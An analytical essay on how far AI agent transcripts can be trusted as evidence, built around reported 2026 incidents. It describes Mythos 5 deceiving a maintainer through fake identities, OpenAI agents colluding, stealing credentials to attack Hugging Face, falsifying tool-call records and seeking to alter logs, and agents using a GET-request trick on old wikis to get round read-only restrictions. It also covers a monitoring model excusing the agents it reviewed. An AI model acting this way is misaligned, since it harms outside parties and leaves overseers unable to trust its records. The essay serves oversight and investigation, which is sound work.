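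In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found no evidence of resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic in July, AISI took no position on what the model had believed, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

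Anthropic's review of the same incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The evidence for the deception is unusually firm because the model presented itself to the maintainer as several different people, regardless of what it had written in its reasoning about whether the maintainer was real.

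AISI's researchers then replayed the episode without internet access, starting from a compacted summary of the run just before the model submitted its malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model's original summary had called real people "personas" and parts of the real environment a "sim", which carried its mistake forward into the rest of the run. The researchers replaced that language with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. From each version, they separately let the model continue for up to 50 turns and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

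With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. This matches Anthropic's finding that more evidence changed the model's statements, but only an explicit statement or prohibition reliably changed its actions in most runs.

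Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result again depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was planted, though many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 34% it argued that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 12% it again cited the date.

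Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Ordinary carelessness would have produced some errors in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, since less capable Claude models made fewer. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though they couldn't test this without access to the training data. These arguments came from the model's answers to questions, but similar ones appeared in a preliminary look at its recorded reasoning.

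The reasoning therefore does not meet the third condition for a useful record. A mother's medical notes may omit an infection because the doctor was busy, which is unrelated to whether her child later falls ill. But Mythos 5's mistakes about its surroundings were tied to the act under investigation. Recording them before the outcome was known did not remove the bias, because it came from what the model was already trying to do.

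Statements about simulation will complicate other investigations too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. In AISI's replays, models that wrote that they were in a simulation were correct. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' replies were fabricated in 89% of runs of a related test, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident.

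That related test used 100 invented scenarios to see how often models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test as an alignment test 45% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

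Despite their doubts, Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on recorded reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it. In the 100 scenarios, for example, neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so the two models would look equally safe if investigators only counted attacks. But in their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry one out. OpenAI's more capable models did attack, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, which is what we would expect if practical obstacles had stopped GPT-5.5.

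## Can the log itself be false or incomplete?

Anthropic and AISI could doubt what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings because they could compare it with the model's tool calls. That comparison is reliable only if the transcript shows the tool calls correctly. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI deliberately falsified some of their tool calls.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises have not been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software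 packages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents then attacked the company's servers, mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

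The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

### Tool calls that never ran

In at least 96 of the transcripts (over 7%), agents had made the record show something other than what ran. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", and there was no pause.

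All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one, and easy to recognise. But 96 is a minimum, because the AI model that the investigators used to search the transcripts for tampering missed several cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier search for deception in general found none of the falsified tool calls.

A more careful falsification would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule one out. They doubt that agents went straight from crude tests to tampering that left no trace, because they would expect to have seen some cases in between. They also saw no messages announcing that agents had succeeded, though they did not search the board thoroughly for them. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody knows how often the transcript search would catch a good forgery. Investigators could measure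 this by planting falsified tool calls in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

The agents did leave other evidence in the full transcript, where the preparatory steps they had to take remained visible. They also wrote openly about what they were doing and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though at least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent remarked with excitement that it had not received the real output.

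A tool call is normally better evidence of what an agent did than anything the agent writes about it. In these transcripts, however, the record of the tool call was false and the self-report next to it was true. An investigator who had dismissed the reasoning as unreliable would have been more likely to accept the false entry.

Agents also sought to change earlier entries. Many edited or deleted log files they could reach, usually reasoning, correctly, that a scorer would not use those files. These edits did not affect the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no successful change to an earlier entry up to 13 July, when the period they examined ended. Agents broke further into OpenAI's systems over the next six days, so a later change is possible.

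OpenAI acknowledges in its report that models tried to tamper with their logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with what Wijk and colleagues found, which was altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the log, or if OpenAI was describing other runs, but its report does not make this clear.

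### Writing for a scorer

Within hours of founding the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise without completing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped that falsifying tool calls would make a calculated flag look like the result of a genuine attack.

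Whenever the investigators saw agents reason about falsifying transcripts, the agents were concerned with this scorer, not human readers. But as far as the investigators could tell, no such scorer was in use. OpenAI did not check transcripts in these exercises, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the calculated flag.

Berdahl and colleagues suggested that clinicians' notes can have a similar problem when an insurer bases pay on them. A doctor who worries about being sued may have another reason to make the notes look complete.

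Most unsupported entries in medical notes probably come from templates and habit, whereas the agents were trying to fabricate evidence because they expected someone to judge them by their logs. If developers start to reward or penalise models based on their transcripts, a model that has learned to pursue high scores will have more reason to alter its transcripts.

### What the transcripts left out

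To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and had AI agents look for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent responsible but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing that part of the run. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

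Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This figure is the transcripts' sensitivity, with the board as the standard. With a sample of 100, chance alone gives a range of about 86% to 97%.

An earlier round of the test showed its value. The investigators then had about 285 transcripts and could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages, found that roughly 30% could be matched, and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

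The 90% figure covers only the main message board. An agent that read the board but never posted could not appear in the sample, and agents also exchanged messages and files elsewhere. OpenAI estimates the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the package store. The investigators think agents used channels outside the store much less.

Some of the missing activity was lost in resets. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment. A reset returned the container to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of the transcript. The investigators estimated that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

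A reset erased both the log and the agent's memory of the same period, so the agent could not have told an investigator what happened. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. They survived because the board was on a different system.

Losing a few per cent of the record at random would do little harm, but some of these losses may not have been random, and the record may be least complete for the agents that tampered most. Agents considered triggering resets to remove evidence that they had seen a calculated flag, although they apparently never managed to do so. Experiments in falsifying tool calls also seem to have crashed some runs, cutting their transcripts short, and weak evidence suggests that they set off some of the resets.

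### Working out when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the investigators devised their own method.

Agents sometimes learned the real time during a run, for example by asking the computer for the date. The investigators located these moments and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw time *t*₁ at entry *m* and time *t*₂ at entry *n*, the estimated time of an entry *k* between them is

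*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *m*)/(*n* − *m*)

If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, the estimated time for entry 220 is 10:10. This estimate assumes that every entry took equally long, so one slow command can make it inaccurate.

To check the estimated times, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this check mostly covers the stretches where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. For the ten that lay between known times, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

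OpenAI's report has its own timeline, which allows another comparison. All times are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Message board begins | 8 July, about 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Hugging Face server discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

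The last three rows agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. The reports differ on what the agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report two working credentials, and OpenAI reports 14.

The seven-hour gap in the first row probably reflects two different definitions of when the board began, rather than a clock error. The founding agent created test entries in the package store about seven hours before it posted its first request for help. OpenAI seems to date the board from the first entry, and Wijk and colleagues from the first message that the agent meant others to read. Even a perfect timestamp would not settle which was the beginning, because that depends on what the agent was trying to do.

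Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect the account of a six-day incident, but they can obscure the order of events among agents that react to one another quickly. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method spread across the board. Wijk and colleagues could not tell why the earlier methods had not spread, and suggest that the estimated times may be wrong.

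### The record as a remedy

Apart from the reconstructed times, the OpenAI transcripts were recorded as the events happened, so they meet the first condition for a remedy. They only partly meet the second, ignorance of the outcome. Software saved each entry before anyone knew that the agents would break into Hugging Face, but the agents expected their conduct to be judged, and some tampered with the record in the hope of eventually changing the verdict. A radiographer's note written years before a child's illness is safe from that kind of interference.

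The transcripts fail the third condition, that errors be unrelated to the outcome, because agents trying to cheat wrote the falsified entries and their experiments probably caused some of the gaps. A study comparing agents that tampered to those that didn't would therefore have worse data on the first group. It would also lack a proper control group, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's location, so agents that never found the board are missing.

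How much false or missing entries matter depends on the claim. Hundreds of transcripts describe the attack on Hugging Face, so a few such entries could not change the conclusion that it happened. Claims about a single agent are less secure, because its transcript may be one of those with a gap at the crucial moment. Claims that something never happened are also less secure, such as the finding that no agent tried to warn a human about the attack.

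### AI agents as readers

The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using computing credits worth about $400,000. For each type of behaviour, such as tampering or deceiving people, Sol went through every transcript, picked out relevant passages and rated their importance. Other Sol agents then wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could.

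One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting humans, only three to six of the ten cases it returned were real. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read that much text in six days.

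Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which is more worrying than random mistakes would be. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, it replied that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

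Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated. Sol had a further conflict of interest, since about one in 20 of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no case in which Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

A reader that tends to excuse what it reads makes errors in one direction, so reading more does not cancel them out. This affects the evidence about motives, because Sol labelled 97 of 100 agents as having joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, and the investigators did not have time to check those labels carefully. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans also rests largely on Sol's reading. Having a model from another developer read a sample of the same transcripts would show how far such findings depend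 on the reader.

Hugging Face investigated the attack on it using a model from a different developer than the attacking model's, but not deliberately, since it did not yet know which model had attacked it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed them to analyse. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

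Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model in the incident or resample from it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. For about 95% of the agents, the investigators had written reasoning but no way to test it.

### What other records could confirm

The message board was the best check on the transcripts because it was on a separate system. If a transcript shows an agent posting a message and the same message is on the board, the agent did post it. Anything the agent claims in the message, such as a breakthrough, is still only a self-report.

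Anyone could post to the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, an elementary form of tamper-evident logging, but only 429 messages had valid signatures by the end of that day. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed much, since they had little reason to, but cannot rule it out.

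Hugging Face's records come from outside OpenAI. In late July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline that Willison (2026) described as extremely detailed. Such a timeline can confirm which commands reached Hugging Face's servers and when, regardless of what OpenAI's transcripts contain. But these records were not entirely out of the agents' reach, because the agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines.

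Hugging Face's log and OpenAI's transcripts are more informative together. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded had failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, noticed that every destructive command to its cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. Carreira inferred that the agent was exploring what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. In OpenAI's transcripts, one agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using the stolen credentials. The log shows the restraint, and the transcript gives a possible reason for it, at least for one agent. Simulating commands is also a good way to learn what an account is allowed to do, so caution may not be the whole explanation.

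Identifying the attacker also took both companies' records. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew only that an autonomous agent system was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

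Investigators cannot use Hugging Face's log to check the falsified tool calls, because the agents ran those tests inside OpenAI's systems. Any independent record of what really ran would have to come from OpenAI.

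## What changes when the developer makes, keeps and selects the logs?

A hospital that once X-rayed a pregnant woman usually has no stake in what a study of childhood leukaemia finds. Its staff recorded the X-ray in order to treat her, and nobody is accusing the hospital of anything. When an AI developer's model has broken into somebody else's computers, however, the developer's reputation and legal liability depend on what people find in the log. The developer also stores the log and wrote the software that produces it.

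A closer parallel is a lawsuit in which a patient sues a hospital and the hospital's own notes are the main evidence. The notes may be accurate, but the hospital decided what its staff had to write down, it has held the file ever since, and its lawyers handle the patient's request for documents. One condition for a useful record was that whoever made it did not know the outcome. In a lawsuit, everyone who handles the file after the injury knows the outcome, and that knowledge can influence the evidence even if the original entry was made in good faith.

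### Altered medical records

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, altered his records to make the deaths look natural. On the day Winifred Mellor died in 1998, he typed a history of heart trouble into her file and dated the entries to earlier months. But the surgery's software had also stored when he typed each entry, apparently without his knowledge, and the police recovered the actual times from his computer.

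When a patient sues, however, the hospital usually holds the access log as well as the notes. Wijk and colleagues had less evidence when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it gave them, and they noticed no sign that it had.

### What the developer records and keeps

A developer makes its first choices about what to log long before anything goes wrong. For example, OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. OpenAI probably had no incident in mind when it set up its logging that way.

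The developer has a more direct interest in how long it keeps logs, because a surviving log can become evidence against it. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that users had deleted many of the conversations themselves and expected them to be gone. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

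The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those involving the publishers' work. In November the court ordered it to hand over all 20 million, partly because conversations without any copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's own defence. In epidemiological terms, those conversations are the controls, and without them nobody could tell whether copying was common or rare.

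OpenAI had a serious privacy argument for deletion, and deletion also suited its legal position. An outsider cannot tell from a deletion policy which reason mattered more to the company.

### Which runs the developer searches

A log is useful only if somebody looks at it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. It traced the attack to its own agents only after an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and it disclosed this publicly two days later.

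Before its July report, Anthropic searched for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. It used AI agents to get through the transcripts quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

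Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents working under other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

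The first search had therefore found three of the four serious incidents that Anthropic knew of by September. To choose the right transcripts, Anthropic had to know which tests could reach the internet, and the incidents happened because it was wrong about that.

The second search found all four incidents, but this is only a modest check because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first scan could have missed an incident if the transcript showed no obvious sign of internet access. The review also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models' conduct, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that the model's targets were simulated.

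### What OpenAI gave its outside investigators

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

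OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three questions from the list METR had recently published for such investigations: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

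OpenAI set the period to start on 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to its package store, and to end on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators had no remit to check whether a model had gained this access earlier. Nearly all the transcripts they saw came from 7 July or later. They did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

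The investigators initially had two days. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader selection. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities that agents had used. That is a sensible way to find an attack, but it gives a poor idea of how typical the attack was. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack. The share would probably be much higher among transcripts chosen for signs of the attack, and agents that declined to take part could easily be missing.

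On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI said that assembling it would take much more time, and chose to proceed with the existing transcripts as long as the report described the gaps. In their next draft, the investigators warned that they probably had data on only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its own test, then invited them back for a third visit and supplied the fuller set.

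The wider data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would probably not have mentioned the falsified calls.

Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents has broader terms:

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: four incidents |
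|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | Almost all from 7 to 13 July | Some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

Anthropic announced these terms before METR had reported, so they describe what it promised rather than what METR received.

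### Who edits the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of the arrangement. The private version contained over 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and how often the agents' containers reset. It commented on several drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places.

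The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI would be, because the investigators had seen the redacted material. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

The investigators worked only on OpenAI's premises, which caused further gaps. One agent, for example, seemed to decide to sacrifice its own task for an experiment that might help the others. The investigators added this episode to the report after they had left, and could not tell from their notes whether the agent had gone through with it.

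Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it does not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also praise OpenAI for answering their questions openly and for bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

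Critics have mostly objected to the terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion, which gave METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to OpenAI to have as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

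Time pressure also made the investigators depend more on AI to read the transcripts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, one of the three, "semi-jokingly" called their work a "slop-vestigation" for this reason.

Krueger and METR describe much the same pressure but disagree about how far it undermines the work. The report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, including the falsified tool calls, which suggests that the company did not use its right of redaction to hide the main findings. The narrow scope is harder to defend, because even candid answers to the investigators' seven questions could not show whether the attack was part of a pattern.

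OpenAI published its own report the same day, and the investigators did not see it beforehand. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and gives only a hypothetical example of the messages the agents exchanged. Hugging Face's account, by contrast, includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

### Posts that outsiders found first

Nine days after the two reports appeared, outsiders published evidence of an earlier incident. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, of a group called the Nightingale Collective, had searched the open web for traces of AI agents.

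*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their method, which used a weakness in some old websites. A web browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit something, such as a completed form. A developer can try to make an agent's internet access read-only by blocking POST requests. But some old sites also accept an edit written into the address of a GET request, so an agent can post a message while appearing only to fetch a page. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what software might allow this, and its answer was early wikis, including those that run on UseModWiki.

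The search led them to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there and about 1,000 on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed tasks that required them to look things up online. They left one another answers, shared ways around their restrictions, and tried to work out how the questions were generated to predict the next ones.

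| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEwiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts removing them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically, and make backups whose names begin with ZZZ |
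| 21 June | Somebody browses the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not disclosed the incident |

The wiki's edit history still contained the text that the moderator had deleted, and the researchers used it to rebuild and publish the pages. The wiki belonged to neither OpenAI nor the researchers, and its software had saved each edit as it arrived. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had mostly lacked this kind of outside record.

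The edit history did not show why the agents did any of this. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers had the posts but not the agents' reasoning, and acknowledged that they did not fully understand what the agents had done. The link to OpenAI was an educated guess until the company confirmed it. More than 3,700 names appeared on the posts, some of them variations on "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can pick a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies use. Willison wondered whether later agents had learned in training which wiki to look for, which could be checked only in OpenAI's records.

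Outsiders also cannot tell when OpenAI found out. The visits on 21 June, followed by the sudden stop, suggest that somebody there knew by then. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before publication and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four unnamed people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on public websites.

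OpenAI explained that it had classed the incident as research. It had traditionally described alignment failures in technical publications, and it saw the wiki posts as another example of a kind of failure it had already documented. The Hugging Face attack affected the security of two companies, so it went through the usual process for security incidents, and OpenAI disclosed it a day after tracing it to its own agents. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting cases like the wiki posts, and promised one within weeks.

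The developer may have drawn the distinction sincerely, but its own label then determined whether the public heard about an incident. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

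The period that OpenAI set for METR's investigation began four days after the main editing stopped. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that OpenAI chose the date because of the editing, and it gave a different reason. But investigators who were free to ask about a broader pattern would have had an obvious reason to look at the wiki.

Fortune (2026) reported that other people then found more affected sites within days, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding them. If outsiders detect incidents independently, the share of those incidents that the developer had already disclosed gives a rough estimate of how complete its disclosures are. But this estimate covers only agents that left traces in public places, so it would miss the message board inside OpenAI's package store, which nobody could have found by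 searching the web.

### The Post Office and its computer records

Courts that have to rely on records from a company with a stake in the case need a rule for what to do if nobody can prove the records wrong. England's experience with Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, shows how badly such a rule can work.

Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they repay it, and it prosecuted many of them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions.

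Fujitsu supplied and ran the Post Office's Horizon system and also kept the audit data, a stored copy of each branch's transactions. The Post Office requested extracts for court cases, but its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying more. Fujitsu's staff gave evidence that the system worked. The defendants therefore depended for their evidence on the Post Office, which was prosecuting them and wanted its money back, and on Fujitsu, which wanted to keep its contract.

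Until April 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, partly because it believed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by the data people entered. Parliament agreed, and the courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

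A defendant could still challenge the record, but only with some evidence of a fault, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, had repeatedly asked the Post Office for help with unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge accepted Horizon's figures, and legal costs of about £321,000 left Castleton bankrupt.

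The presumption also didn't account for how cases reached court. Suppose that among 100,000 monthly branch accounts, theft causes 50 shortfalls and software errors cause another 50. Horizon's figures would be correct for 99.95% of the accounts, but half of the shortfalls would be false. Judges and juries saw the accounts with shortfalls, so the system's overall accuracy was little help in deciding whether a particular shortfall was real. Similarly, nearly all the entries in an AI log may be correct, but investigators concentrate on the unusual ones, which are more likely to be wrong.

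About 550 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log that Fujitsu kept of known errors in Horizon. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and that some of these could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had publicly denied that this was possible.

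The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants. The court also found that the Post Office had in effect required defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more convictions.

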